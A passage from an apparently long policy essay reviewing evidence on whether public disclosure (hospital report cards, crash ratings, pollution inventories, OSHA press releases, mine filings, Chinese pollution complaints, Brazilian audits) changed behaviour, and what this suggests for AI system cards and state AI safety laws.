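
In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states, before and after the report cards. They followed heart attack patients, whether or not they later had surgery, as well as patients who had surgery. Hospitals choose whom to operate on, so looking only at surgery patients would have been misleading.

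The researchers found that after the report cards came out, hospitals and surgeons selected healthier patients for bypass surgery, and the sickest patients had worse outcomes. Patients and hospitals were also better matched, but this benefit didn't make up for the harm. The researchers concluded that the report cards had reduced the welfare of patients and society, at least in the short run.

The qualifier "in the short run" is important because hospitals can start refusing patients immediately but may need years to improve their surgery. Recorded death rates after bypass surgery in New York fell after the state began publishing them, which defenders of the report cards cite as evidence that care improved. The fall alone doesn't prove this, since selecting healthier patients would also lower the recorded rate unless the adjustment fully accounted for it.

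An AI developer can often choose its own tests, so it can improve its results by replacing a difficult evaluation with an easy one, just as a surgeon can by choosing lower-risk patients.

### The side that hits the barrier

Car buyers get safety ratings from the American government and from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. In 2012 the institute introduced a crash test in which the driver's-side front corner of a car hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Many cars did badly at first, and manufacturers redesigned them to earn better ratings.

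The institute later checked whether these changes also protected passengers. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger side. Some manufacturers had strengthened the side the institute tested and neglected the other, which is the problem with rewarding only measured tasks.

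Seven vehicles are too few to show how common this was across the industry. The comparison is still informative because it is between two sides of the same car, so differences between manufacturers or buyers can't explain the result. It also suggests that the ratings did some good, since drivers got a stronger structure that they might not have had without the test, and there is no sign that manufacturers weakened the passenger side to pay for it.

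The institute began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017. It could do this because it buys and crashes cars itself and doesn't ask manufacturers to choose the test. An outside evaluator could likewise add a new test for a released AI model.

### When did ratings work?

In *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), a review of research in several industries, Dranove and Jin found mixed results. Customers respond more when a report is easy to understand and tells them something new. Sellers sometimes improve their quality, but sometimes they improve only the published measure. According to Ho and colleagues, report cards led patients to choose better nursing homes, but the effect was minimal. They also write that school grades affected house prices, but less over time because the grades fluctuated so much.

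A 2014 review by George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman found little data showing that disclosure policies work. It presented the Los Angeles restaurant grade cards as a model of success, but in 2019 Ho and colleagues challenged the finding that the cards reduced illness. The evidence that customers notice simple grades is therefore stronger than the evidence that grades protect them.

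It also matters whether customers see safety information while they are choosing. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco, reports that showing hygiene scores to people choosing a restaurant reduced their intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning about the worst restaurants reduced intentions to buy from them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one, which suggests some improved, though the study measured inspection results, not illness.

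A rating also has to be hard to manipulate. Independent inspectors graded Los Angeles restaurants, but the scores still bunched at 90. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure, describes work by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York. Independent inspection gives sellers less control over their ratings but doesn't guarantee that the ratings are accurate.

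AI system cards do poorly on most of these conditions.

| | Is the measure simple? | Do customers see it when choosing? | Who produces the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Yes, one letter | Yes, in the window | County inspectors |
| Water reports | Partly, since they list violations | Customers have no choice of supplier | The supplier, under state supervision |
| Heart surgery report cards | Fairly, a death rate | Sometimes, but not in an emergency | The state, from hospital data |
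| Crash-test ratings | Yes | Often | The government or the insurers' institute |
| AI system cards | No | Sometimes | Mostly the developer |

A system card contains many technical results, and developers choose their own tests, so customers can't compare two cards the way diners compare restaurants' letter grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* uses letter grades, which are much simpler, but it grades companies rather than particular models.

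It may be impossible to give an AI model one grade that suits everyone. Phillip Leslie said of health insurers in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005) that some customers want the cheapest provider, while others want high quality at any price. He also warned that insurers might pursue a good grade even if its criteria weren't right for them. A bank may care most about whether a model leaks data, while a parent may care about how it talks to a child. Separate grades for separate risks would help, but each added grade makes the system harder to use.

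A business can read a system card before signing a contract, but someone who opens a chatbot on a phone is unlikely to see it. A short warning on the page where people choose a model would be closer to the Yelp experiment.

System cards are also easy to manipulate, because the developer usually runs the tests itself and decides which results to emphasise.

Violations fell even though the water reports were neither especially simple nor useful for choosing a supplier. This may be because the reports showed customers when a supplier had broken a legal limit. Regulators had already decided what was unsafe, and Bennear and Olmstead describe disclosure as adding to those rules rather than replacing them. The state AI laws set no such limits, so a system card can reveal a serious risk without showing that the developer has broken any rule.

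## Did publishing hazards reduce harm to workers and neighbours?

People who live beside a chemical plant usually buy nothing from it, so they can't punish it for pollution by shopping elsewhere. Most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic or cyberattack would be in the same position. Workers have a little more power, because they can quit or bargain with their employer. American regulators have publicised hazards to both groups, and the evidence that people became safer is in some ways better than the equivalent evidence for customers. Researchers in two of the best studies could check the result against serious accidents or samples of river water.

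### Toxic emissions and share prices

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database, in 1986. Manufacturing plants that release more than a set amount of a listed toxic chemical must report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but the inventory doesn't limit their emissions. The EPA published figures in June 1989, and reported emissions fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999.

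Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, asked whether journalists and investors learned anything new from the 1989 figures. If investors learn something bad about a company, its shares should do worse that day than the market's movement would predict. For example, if a share that normally moves in line with the market falls by 0.5% on a day when the market rises by 1%, its "abnormal return" is −1.5%. Hamilton found negative abnormal returns for the companies in the inventory. Investors could have had purely financial reasons to sell, since heavy pollution can lead to lawsuits, clean-up costs and stricter rules.

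Konar and Cohen (1997) found in *Information As Regulation* that the companies whose shares fell most on the day the figures came out later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. This is what one would expect if falling share prices put pressure on managers.

But the same pattern could appear without any pressure. Suppose a company normally releases 100 tonnes a year, but a leak raises that to 150 in the year of the first report. Investors are shocked, its shares fall, and the next year it is back to 100 whether or not its managers looked at the share price. The companies with the worst figures may also have had the cheapest cuts left to make. Bui points out in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that research on the inventory consisted mainly of share-price studies. These show that investors noticed the figures, but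 they don't show what made emissions fall. Nobody kept a comparable record before the inventory, so researchers can't check whether emissions were already falling.

The plants also wrote the reports themselves. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared plants' reported air emissions with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always measure similar ones. The paper also used Benford's law, under which about 30% of the figures in many natural data sets start with a 1 and fewer than 5% start with a 9. If the monitors' readings follow this pattern and the plants' reports don't, somebody may have guessed or invented the reported figures.

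A monitor picks up chemicals from every source nearby, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a particular plant falsified its report. "Not always" also allows for many real reductions. The inventory probably did lead some companies to pollute less, but the reported 40% drop is a poor measure of how much. Some of that drop may not have happened, and other rules or cheaper technology may explain part of the rest.

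### One press release, many workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, can visit only a tiny share of workplaces each year. In May 2009 it began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications but never announced the rule. Other employers could learn of the new risk of publicity only by seeing a press release or hearing about one.

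Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to measure the effect with a regression discontinuity design. An employer with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but is more likely to appear in the newspaper. Johnson therefore compared what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector near an employer just above the cutoff with what they found at those near an employer just below it.

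OSHA often broke its own rule, so the calculation needs a second step. Within 5 kilometres, Johnson found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection when the original penalty was just above the cutoff. But crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. If press releases explain the whole difference, the effect of one is

0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection.

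This is a 73% fall from the figure of about 2.3 that inspectors otherwise found. The effect was smaller further away. The ranges below are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from Johnson's standard errors.

| Distance from the publicised workplace | Estimated fall in violations | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | 73% | 19% to 100% |
| Up to 10 km | 36% | 2% to 71% |
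| Up to 25 km | 37% | 12% to 62% |
| Up to 50 km | 30% | 8% to 52% |

The 73% figure attracted the most attention, but it is very imprecise. The evidence that violations fell at all is much stronger. In a longer draft, Johnson (2017) moved the cutoff to arbitrary amounts, and the effect disappeared. Two of OSHA's regions had used a $40,000 cutoff for years before 2009, and during that time the effect appeared only in those regions. Workplaces in other sectors didn't improve at any distance.

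Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, said in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with improving it. The penalty cutoff for press releases largely answers this objection, because those other things should be about the same on either side of it. His other complaint is harder to answer. An employer with a hundred small violations might never receive a penalty large enough for a press release, although it could be more dangerous than one with a single large violation.

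Fewer violations don't guarantee fewer injuries, so Johnson also counted inspections that OSHA opened because a worker had died or at least three had gone to hospital. Employers can't easily hide such accidents. In the 2017 draft, groups of workplaces near an employer just above the cutoff had 0.13 fewer of these inspections over three years, or about 47% fewer. Serious accidents are rare and the result is only just statistically significant, but it is consistent with the drop in violations.

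### Why did the neighbours improve?

The effect depended on how common unions were in the county. Among workplaces within 10 kilometres, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection where unions were common and made no difference where they were rare. Johnson concludes that employers wanted to avoid costly demands from workers, even at workplaces without a union, where owners may fear that staff will form one. Heavily unionised counties differ from others in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison at the cutoff.

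Employers may also have learned what OSHA was looking for. If so, we would expect them to have fixed the kinds of violation described in the press release and ignored the rest. Violations of the publicised kinds fell by 0.22 per inspection, and all other violations fell by the same amount. In his draft, Johnson took a similar result as evidence against this explanation. But the other kinds were more common to begin with, so the publicised kinds fell by about 25% and the rest by about 15%. Some employers could have been reacting to the inspectors and others to their own workers.

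Business customers sometimes responded to published hazards too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after an OSHA press release described the manufacturer's safety violations. Starbucks could buy flavouring from many other suppliers.

Johnson's best-known claim is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match one press release. He explained the calculation to Safety+Health. In the three years after a press release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and these find about 30% fewer violations than they otherwise would. An earlier study had found that inspecting a workplace reduces violations at its next inspection by 48%. The number of inspections with the same effect is therefore roughly

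311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 194,

and the gap between this and 210 is presumably due to rounding. The figure depends heavily on the radius. Johnson's 2017 draft used only the 20 or so inspections within 5 kilometres and arrived at "at least 40".

The two numbers are not evidence that OSHA could do without inspectors, because every press release in the study reported what an inspector had found. The calculation also counts only an inspection's effect on the inspected workplace, though word of an ordinary fine may worry other employers too. The Trump administration later ended the policy.

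### Telling investors what the website already showed

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about finance. Mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, must list their mines' serious violations, proposed penalties and deaths in those reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger at a mine, the owner must tell investors within four business days.

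The Mine Safety and Health Administration had already been publishing each mine's inspections, violations and injuries online since 2000, and typically posted inspection results within a day. The law added no new facts about the mines, so any effect must have come from a change in who saw them and how easily.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared the mines of SEC-registered companies with other mines, before and after the law. In the 2016 draft, violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, relative to the other mines. Coal mines also produced less per hour of work, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. The lost output is a good sign that the change was real, since a company that only improved its paperwork would have had no reason to mine more slowly.

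The website listed each mine's violations separately, so an investor who wanted a company's record had to find all its mines and add them up. Few people seem to have tried, given that the site ranked 54,506th in the United States by traffic. Investors already read financial reports, so including the total there makes it easier to find. It also makes it harder for a fund manager, or the mining company's own directors, to claim that they didn't know about the violations.

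Investors reacted when a company reported an imminent danger. Its shares fell by 0.41% on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. Funds that promised socially responsible investment reacted most strongly. Both the fall in shares and the reduction in holdings were greater when a violation appeared in a filing as well as on the website, even though the website usually had it first. Managers who cared about the share price therefore had a new reason to fix a dangerous mine.

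Public anger about Upper Big Branch might have pushed SEC-registered companies to improve even without the Dodd-Frank disclosure rule. To test this, Christensen and colleagues examined the response to a 2006 law that Congress passed after two accidents killed 14 workers. That law applied to every mine, and mines owned by SEC-registered companies responded in the same way as other mines. The two groups' safety records had also followed similar trends for the ten years before Dodd-Frank. These findings make the disaster a less likely explanation, though Upper Big Branch killed twice as many people as the earlier accidents and may have drawn more attention to large companies.

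The minor violations that companies didn't have to disclose did not increase, which suggests that inspectors weren't going easier on these companies by recording serious violations as minor ones. The injury figures are less certain because mine operators report injuries themselves, so part of the 13% drop could be under-reporting.

### Salt in the rivers

Fracking pumps fluid into rock to release oil and gas, and brings large amounts of toxic, salty wastewater to the surface. From about 2010, many states required operators to disclose where each newly fractured well was, who ran it and which chemicals they had used. These rules set no limits on pollution, and many observers doubted that they would reduce it.

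Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, used 325,351 measurements of surface water, which avoided the Toxics Release Inventory's weakness of relying on companies' reports of their own pollution. The measurements came from 2,209 watersheds (areas of land that drain into a common outlet), and the data covered 16 states and 154,324 wells from 2006 to 2019. They looked for four substances that fracking wastewater contains in high concentrations: bromide, chloride, barium and strontium.

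States introduced their rules at different times, so the researchers could compare watersheds with fracking and nearby ones without it, before and after each rule. Salt concentrations fell by 9% to 14% where there was fracking, although the fall in bromide was generally not statistically significant. Other measures of water quality, which reflect economic activity but not fracking, didn't improve in the same way. Salt concentrations also didn't fall significantly in watersheds that had only conventional drilling, which the rules didn't cover.

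The timing of the salt spikes also suggests that they came from wastewater. Salt levels normally spike between 91 and 180 days after drilling starts, when a new well brings up a lot of wastewater. After the disclosure rules, these spikes were 22% smaller. Spills and leaks became less likely too. Companies opened slightly fewer wells and got as much oil and gas from each as before, so most of the improvement came from companies handling wastewater more carefully.

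Local pressure seems to be why water quality improved. Soon after the rules took effect, local newspapers covered fracking's environmental effects more, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers, and protests became more common. Water quality improved most in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group, and in those with the most coverage and protest. It also improved more where publicly listed companies owned more of the wells. Residents can press regulators as well as companies, and experiments on pollution have tested pressure on regulators separately.

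Bonetti and colleagues compare this pressure to a tax on pollution. It corresponds to *x* in the earlier example of the $30 million safeguard. However, they couldn't assign newspapers or protesters to counties at random. A county with an active environmental group may also have better-informed landowners or stricter local officials. The evidence that the rules made the water cleaner is therefore stronger than the evidence that this pressure was the reason.

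### Would AI developers feel the same pressure?

In the workplace and fracking cases, someone other than the company measured the results. The Toxics Release Inventory relied on companies' own figures, some of which researchers came to distrust. Outsiders can sample a river to check for pollution from fracking, but they have no comparable way to check how an AI developer supervises its internal models. Catastrophes are also too rare to count the way mining injuries are counted, so any effect of disclosure on AI safety is hard to measure.

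For publicity to work, people also need to know whom to blame. OSHA's press releases named the employer, and the mine reports named the mine owners. Residents near fracking wells usually couldn't trace polluted water to one operator, but they knew who was drilling nearby. System cards and safety frameworks also identify the developer, while a fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it. The fracking study suggests that pressure can work without tracing each harm, but those residents had only a few local operators to blame. Anger at "AI companies" in general, or a threat of stricter laws for all of them, would give each developer little incentive to improve its safeguards, because one developer's safeguards would have too little effect on either.

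Most of the benefit that Johnson measured came from employers that OSHA had not named, so the number of similar firms matters. One press release could influence hundreds of workplaces, but there are only a few frontier developers to deter. They follow one another closely, though, and wouldn't need a local newspaper to hear about a rival's scandal. Johnson found no effect across sectors, which suggests that firms building products on these models might take less notice.

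Finally, somebody has to be able to penalise the company. AI researchers are hard to replace and can move to a competitor, so developers may fear their reaction, as employers in unionised counties feared their workers' reaction. But AI staff would mostly be protecting strangers and might lose pay by doing so, whereas union members were protecting themselves. Business customers could do what Starbucks did if another developer offered an equally good model. People at risk from an AI-assisted attack live all over the world and, unlike residents near a well, have no obvious place to protest.

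Investors are a less certain source of pressure. A mining company's safety record affects its main business, while Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a poor test result for one model might barely move their share prices. Mining investors could also expect fines or even closure after a bad inspection, whereas SB 53's small fines give AI investors much less to fear. Repeating safety information in financial reports could still help, since few investors are likely to read system cards. But the information would have to suggest a real cost to the company, or investors would have to care about safety for its own sake.

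Both the mine filings and OSHA's press releases reported violations that government inspectors had found. A system card is more like an entry in the Toxics Release Inventory. Under California's law, the closest equivalent to an OSHA press release would be an announcement by the Attorney General that a developer had broken its own safety framework.

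## Do informed citizens get more from their regulators?

If a large developer breaks its own safety framework, California's Attorney General decides whether to sue it under SB 53. A lawsuit takes up lawyers' time and may antagonise an important employer. People put at risk by the developer's models therefore depend on the Attorney General's decision as well as the developer's. Public information might influence that decision by showing citizens when the Attorney General has not acted on a violation.

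### When does enforcement pay?

An official has a political reason to enforce a rule when

expected political loss from not enforcing > cost of enforcing.

An official responsible for a failure could lose votes, a promotion or a superior's goodwill. Information increases the expected loss only if citizens notice the failure, blame that official and can do something about it.

Suppose that enforcing a rule against a large employer costs an official 10 in lost support, and that angry citizens could cost him 100 if he doesn't enforce it. There is a 50% chance that they notice, a 40% chance that they then blame the right official, and a 40% chance that they can then act. His expected loss is

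0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 8,

so he does nothing. If news coverage raises the chance that they notice to 80%, the expected loss is 12.8 and he enforces the rule. But if several agencies share the job, and the chance that citizens blame the right one falls to 10%, the same coverage produces an expected loss of only 3.2.

*The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) develops a fuller version of this argument for disaster relief. Its model has three types of politician. Altruists always help people in need, selfish politicians never do, and opportunists help if it improves their chances of re-election. Citizens can't directly see how hard a politician is working, but some learn from the media that he has helped, so they know he isn't selfish. If 20% of politicians are altruists, 30% are selfish and 50% are opportunists, the chance that a politician who helped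 is an altruist is 20 ÷ (20 + 50), or about 29%. An unknown challenger has only a 20% chance of being one, so these citizens vote for the incumbent.

Opportunists therefore work harder when more people will hear about their efforts and more of those people vote. Suppose vulnerable citizens make up 40% of the electorate, and the incumbent's share of the other votes is equally likely to be anything from 30% to 70%. Better news coverage raises the share of vulnerable citizens who know about his efforts from 70% to 90%. In the model, the better coverage adds 20 percentage points to his chance of winning if 60% of vulnerable citizens vote, and 10 points if 30% do. An opportunist who is certain to win or certain to lose makes no effort.

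Besley and Burgess tested these predictions on sixteen Indian states from 1958 to 1992. When food production fell by 10%, states with median newspaper circulation distributed about 1% more food, while those at the 75th percentile distributed 2.28% more. States with more newspapers also spent more on relief after floods damaged crops. Governments were more responsive where turnout was higher and political competition was closer.

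The pattern came from newspapers in regional languages, which were more likely to cover local disasters and to reach the people who needed relief. Circulation in English and Hindi made no clear difference. Richer or better-educated states might have had both more newspapers and better governments, but this explanation is less convincing because general prosperity should have increased English and Hindi circulation too. Besley and Burgess got similar results when they used differences in newspaper ownership to predict circulation. That method works only if ownership affects relief solely through circulation, which is hard to prove.

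Flood victims know whether they received food, but people whom good regulation saves from an AI-assisted cyberattack never find out, so they don't credit the regulator. Citizens who want to reward or punish AI regulators would therefore have to judge them on their enforcement, which they can do only if they know about the violations.

### Polluters in plain sight

In China, local regulators enforce national pollution limits but don't face voters. Since 2013 they have had to publish hourly emissions from major polluters, along with the legal limits. By January 2020 automatic monitors covered 24,620 industrial firms, which produced more than 75% of the country's industrial emissions. Anyone could look up a violation online, yet more than a third of these firms broke a limit in 2019.

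For *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues interviewed regulators and joined some of their inspections to find out why. Almost all the large polluters they visited had the equipment to comply but sometimes switched it off to save energy. Local politicians wanted regulators to protect growth and jobs, which usually meant going easy on important firms. But a protest about pollution could end an official's career, so regulators also had a reason to act when the public was unhappy.

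The researchers then ran an experiment from May to December 2020. They randomly assigned each firm to a control group, a private-appeal group or a public-appeal group. Each day they looked for firms that had broken a limit, and graduate students who didn't know which group each firm was in removed false alarms, such as readings from plants that had stopped production. If a violating firm was in the private-appeal group, a volunteer complained to the regulator by direct message, website or hotline, or telephoned the firm. If it was in the public-appeal group, a volunteer posted essentially the same complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator.

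| Group | Share of firms | Chance of a violation on a given day | Equivalent days in violation per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 1/7 | 0.94% | 3.4 |
| Private appeal | 5/7 | 0.71% | 2.6 |
| Public appeal | 1/7 | 0.36% | 1.3 |

Private appeals thus reduced violations by about 24% and public ones by about 62%. These are averages across every firm in each group, including the many that never broke a limit and so never received a complaint. Nearly all the improvement came from firms that had broken a limit in the seven weeks before the experiment.

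In the public group, the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in firms' emissions fell by 12.2%, and chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, fell by 3.7%. Private appeals had no statistically significant effect on either. Firms that received public appeals often cut their emissions to less than 40% of the limit, when they could have stopped just below it. This is what we would expect if they had switched their equipment back on.

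Publication alone had not produced this result. The emissions data were public before the experiment and remained public for the control group. The volunteers showed that somebody minded the pollution, but they added no new facts about it.

### Ten extra likes

A public complaint could work by embarrassing the firm or by putting pressure on the regulator. To test the second explanation, Buntaine and colleagues paid a promotion company to add about 10 likes and shares each to a random half of the Weibo posts. The unpromoted posts averaged 0.66. Regulators replied to 15.5% of the unpromoted posts, and their reply rate was about 6 percentage points higher for the promoted ones. Their replies to promoted posts were also about twice as long, counting no reply as zero words, and were over 60% more likely to include proof of an inspection or audit.

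Regulators evidently cared how much attention a complaint received. In the abstract of the published article, Buntaine and colleagues go further, saying that public appeals seem to have shifted regulators' priorities away from promoting growth and towards preventing unrest. Consistent with this interpretation, officials in the last three years of a five-year term, when promotion was closer, responded more to public appeals than those in their first two years. But the researchers couldn't observe what officials were afraid of, and officials at different stages of their terms may differ in other ways.

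There was less evidence for some other explanations. The posts didn't lead more citizens to file their own complaints. In some of the private messages, volunteers threatened to take the matter to a higher level of government, with no detectable effect. Higher officials could already see complaints made through the official hotline and website, so local regulators may have learned nothing new from the threat. Threatening to contact newspapers didn't have a significant effect either, although some of those estimates are imprecise.

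The extra likes came from a company's accounts, so the experiment also shows that officials can respond to fake attention. A polluter could buy likes for complaints about a competitor and draw inspectors away from its own plant. This would be less of a problem where officials can check each complaint against independent measurements, as they could in this experiment.

### Did the other firms get away with more?

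A regulator with few inspectors might respond to complaints by neglecting other firms. To test this, Buntaine and colleagues assigned 95% of firms in 60% of cities to receive appeals after a violation, and 70% of firms in the remaining cities. If complaints only shifted inspectors from some firms to others, control firms should have polluted more in the cities with more appeals.

They didn't pollute significantly more. Firms in the appeal groups committed about 20% fewer violations in the 95% cities than in the 70% cities, possibly because they believed enforcement had become stricter in general. Air-quality stations also recorded about 3.5% less sulphur dioxide in the 95% cities. Both differences are significant only at the 10% level. The air-quality result is useful because firms couldn't tamper with those stations. They might have tampered with their own monitors, though the researchers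 found no increase in suspicious readings there.

The comparison has a weakness because every city had some complaints. If complaints about 70% of firms were already enough to draw inspectors away from the control group, raising the share to 95% might have made little difference. Control firms would then have polluted more than usual in both kinds of city, and the main results would overstate the benefit of complaining.

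Volunteers took less than five minutes to file a complaint. Buntaine and colleagues estimate that public complaints about every violation would prevent about 51,000 violations a year, if firms reacted as they did in the experiment. Officials might pay less attention once such complaints became routine. The effect grew over the first months of the experiment and then held steady, but eight months is too short to tell whether officials would keep paying attention.

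### Telling residents or telling the boss

Publicity had no detectable effect in another Chinese experiment. *Citizen monitoring of waterways decreases pollution in China by supporting government action* (Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt, 2021) studied 160 small urban waterways in Jiangsu province that the government had listed for clean-up. Volunteers tested the water in half of them twice a month for 15 months. For some of these, a local environmental group sent the results to county, city and provincial officials every quarter. For others, volunteers put up eight to ten posters for nearby residents. A third set got both the reports and the posters.

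Professional laboratories then measured the water separately. Pollution was about 19% lower where officials received reports (95% confidence interval 1% to 37%). Posters had no detectable effect on water quality, littering or residents' efforts to get the water cleaned up. The experiment couldn't reliably detect small effects, so the posters may have helped a little.

The public messages in the two experiments were very different, which may be why the results seem to conflict on whether to address the public or the government. The Weibo posts were appeals to a named regulator to deal with a named firm that had broken a legal limit, and other people could watch how the regulator responded. The posters told residents about the water but didn't put any official under public pressure to respond. Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt suggest that many residents saw pollution as the government's problem,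 or took the posters as a sign that somebody was already dealing with it.

The difference may also be due to what officials already knew. Higher authorities rarely inspected small waterways and relied on haphazard data from the local governments they were supposed to supervise, so they learned a lot from regular reports. The factories' emissions data were already online, so the main thing a complaint could add was public attention. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment tested it directly.

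Ratings of whole governments can work similarly. For *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*, Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues (2019) worked with the Institute for Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese non-profit that scores cities from 0 to 100 on how well they disclose pollution information. A city gets 60 points for fully obeying the national disclosure rules and can earn the other 40 by making the information timely and easy to use. The researchers scored 50 cities that the index hadn't covered before, published the scores of 25 chosen at random, and kept the rest secret.

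Both groups started at about 40 points. After a year, the cities whose scores were published averaged 48.8 and the secretly scored cities 41.5. The gap was still about 7 points after two years, but the evidence was weaker, with a 6% probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance if publication had no effect. The secretly scored cities were also improving, perhaps because the central government was tightening its requirements. Secretly scored cities in the same province as a published city improved almost as much as the published cities, so the 7-point gap may understate the effect of publication.

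The higher scores mean that cities disclosed more about pollution, but they don't show that the air or water became cleaner. The researchers had also picked cities they expected to respond well, so other cities might improve less.

Citizens seem to have had little to do with the improvement. Residents of the published cities didn't discuss pollution more on Weibo, and there was only weak evidence that they sent more petitions. None of the 20 local officials interviewed described significant public pressure, but all said that higher levels of government were telling them to disclose more. Anderson and colleagues think the scores worked mainly by making it easier for those higher levels to check on cities. Scoring one city took one person about a week. The evidence for this explanation is only indicative, and some officials may simply have learned from the report, since three of the ten in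 published cities said they had used it to improve.

Their model explains why cheaper checks matter. A local government ignores a rule if it doesn't expect a check, and the central government doesn't want to pay for checks if everyone complies. In equilibrium each side acts somewhat unpredictably, and the chance that the local government ignores the rule is

cost of a check ÷ (public discontent if it ignores the rule × share of that loss which enforcement recovers).

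Suppose a check costs the central government 2, discontent would be a loss of 10 to it, and enforcement recovers half of that loss. Local governments then ignore the rule 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, of the time. If an outside group's scores reduce the cost of a check to 1, the figure falls to 20%. It can't reach zero while checks cost anything, because if local governments always followed the rule, the central government would stop checking and they would start ignoring it again.

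The same reasoning applies to a regulator that checks companies. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should make it easier for the state's Attorney General to find out whether a developer followed its framework. In this model, that would increase compliance even if the public never read the audit summaries.

### Corrupt mayors and village clinics

Voters can remove an official without waiting for a superior to act. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how randomly chosen municipalities spent federal money. It published the findings and passed them to the media. It audited some municipalities before the 2004 elections and others afterwards, so voters in the second group voted without knowing what the auditors would find.

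Ferraz and Finan (2007), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, estimated that publicly released corruption audits in Brazil reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by about 20%, and by more in towns with a radio station. In the 2008 version, they compared towns with the same level of reported corruption, which makes it unlikely that the mayors audited before the election were simply more corrupt. The sample was 373 municipalities, according to *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

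These voters learned from federal auditors that a particular mayor had misused public money, and they could easily punish him in an election. The result doesn't show that the next mayor ran the town better. A mayor who expects an audit may steal less, but he could also become better at hiding the theft.

Later trials that informed voters about politicians were less encouraging. Thad Dunning and colleagues coordinated randomised trials in several countries and reported the combined results in 2019. Non-partisan groups told voters before an election how their politicians had performed, and on average this had no effect on how people voted. The researchers analysed news that was better than voters had expected separately from news that was worse, so opposite reactions to the two don't explain the result.

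The researchers agreed on their analysis before they saw the data, which makes their null result hard to dismiss. A single study is more likely to be published if it has a striking result than if it finds nothing, so the published record can overstate the effect of information. However, the trials tested campaigns by non-partisan groups, which mostly reached voters individually. In Brazil, radio stations broadcast official accusations, and listeners knew that their neighbours had heard them too. This may be why the Brazilian audits had an effect, but the studies also differed in many other ways, including the country and the seriousness of the accusations.

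In research on public services, too, a larger study found weaker effects than an earlier one. In 2009 Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson reported on an experiment with 50 clinics in Uganda. Residents of randomly chosen communities received a report card on their clinic and met its staff to agree on improvements. A year later, deaths among children under five were about a third lower in those communities than in the others. Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson later tested a similar programme with 376 health centres. Treatment and patient satisfaction improved modestly, but child deaths didn't fall and people didn't use the centres more.

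The larger trial deserves more weight on child deaths, because these can vary a lot by chance in a trial of only 50 communities. Conditions in Uganda had changed between the two studies, so the first programme may really have helped at the time. But a regulator that copied it today would have little reason to expect such a large effect.

### Why some officials responded

The Weibo experiment is the best evidence on what made information effective, because the researchers varied how public otherwise similar complaints were. For the other conditions, we have to compare different studies with each other, which is much less reliable.

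One of these conditions is that someone with power over the official cares about the result. Chinese provincial governments wanted cities to meet national targets and could affect local officials' careers. In a democracy, a governor or legislative committee can also put pressure on an agency. Without such a superior, citizens have to apply the pressure themselves, as the Brazilian voters could at an election.

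The information also has to change what somebody believes. If voters already assume that a mayor has misused money on two contracts, he won't lose their votes over an audit that finds two, and he may gain votes from an audit that finds none. The data doesn't always have to be new, though. The Weibo complaints repeated data regulators already had, but they changed the regulators' estimate of how much the public cared.

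Asking for something specific also seems to help. A request to inspect a factory that broke its pollution limit yesterday gives an official a task that he can visibly perform or neglect, whereas a poster about dirty water doesn't.

Citizens could make a similar complaint under the AI laws. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a certain test before every release, but the system card for a new model doesn't mention it. A citizen could publicly ask California's Attorney General to investigate. Like the Weibo posts, the request would name a company, cite a rule that binds it and go to an official who can act. Unlike the volunteers in China, the citizen would have only the company's own documents as evidence. The company might have run the test and left it out of the card, and no public monitor would show whether it had.

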